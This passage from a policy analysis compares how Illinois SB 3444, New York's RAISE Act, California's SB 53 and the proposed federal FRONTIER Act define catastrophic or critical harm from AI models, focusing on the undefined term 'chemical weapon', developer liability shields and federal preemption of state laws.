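SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, was also before the Illinois General Assembly. Its definition of "critical harm" closely resembles New York's 2025 text, including the threshold of 100 people. It does not define "chemical weapon" or refer to another law that does.

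The bill instead uses the term to limit developers' liability. A developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers would therefore benefit from a broad definition, whereas they usually benefit from a narrow one. After a chlorine attack, the developer's lawyers would argue that any chemical used to poison people is a chemical weapon, so that the shield would cover the attack, while the victims' lawyers would argue for the ordinary meaning.

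The casualty threshold would also have a perverse effect. A developer could claim the shield if a chemical attack seriously injured 120 people, but not if it injured 80, because that harm would not be "critical". Victims of the smaller attack could sue as before.

A developer could also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code-of-practice requirements or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill's example of such an evaluation is "an assessment of cyber and biological risks", so a company might gain protection from lawsuits over a chemical attack through an agreement that involved no chemical testing. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which uses California's definition.

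| Draft | Words on chemical harm | Cross-reference to a weapons law | Effect on state definitions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Help with the "development or release" of a chemical weapon | None | Would override most of the duties that depend on them | Introduced in July 2026; not enacted |
| Anthropic's draft | None in the reported blocking clause, which covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | None reported | Would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised to revise it |
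| Illinois SB 3444 | Harm through the "creation or use" of a chemical weapon | None | None in other states; would itself lapse if overlapping federal rules took effect | Not enacted; Illinois adopted SB 315 |

### Federal override of state definitions

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says this clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The states' definitions would remain in law but have little effect. California's might still apply to whistleblowers, because SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" to determine which employees' disclosures it protects, and the summary does not list whistleblowing among the preempted subjects. State criminal definitions of chemical weapons would presumably also remain in effect, since the bill preserves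 generally applicable laws.

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends the bill as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations". That argument is weak for this term because the three state acts use identical words. It would be stronger if New York's office adopted a definition by rule and the other states did not follow.

An earlier version of the bill, the Great American AI Act, would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Grande, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan released it as a discussion draft in June. The FRONTIER Act's override has no end date, and Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to this. The group's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call (2026) that even the three-year draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. *Congress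 Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but judged that its override of state laws made it harmful on balance. If Congress overrode the states and left "chemical weapon" undefined, no state could try a purpose test or add explosives to its reporting rules to see how well that worked.

According to Khan (2026), OpenAI has proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If Congress copied the state clause word for word, the federal law would also leave the term undefined.

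Anthropic has moved toward treating federal law as a minimum. In early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the override in the leaked draft was too broad and wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum standard, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). California could then keep chemical weapons in its definition even if Congress left them out, and developers would have to follow California's broader definition.

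The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, so unless Congress legislates first, the same undefined phrase will be in force in three states when the next Congress begins.
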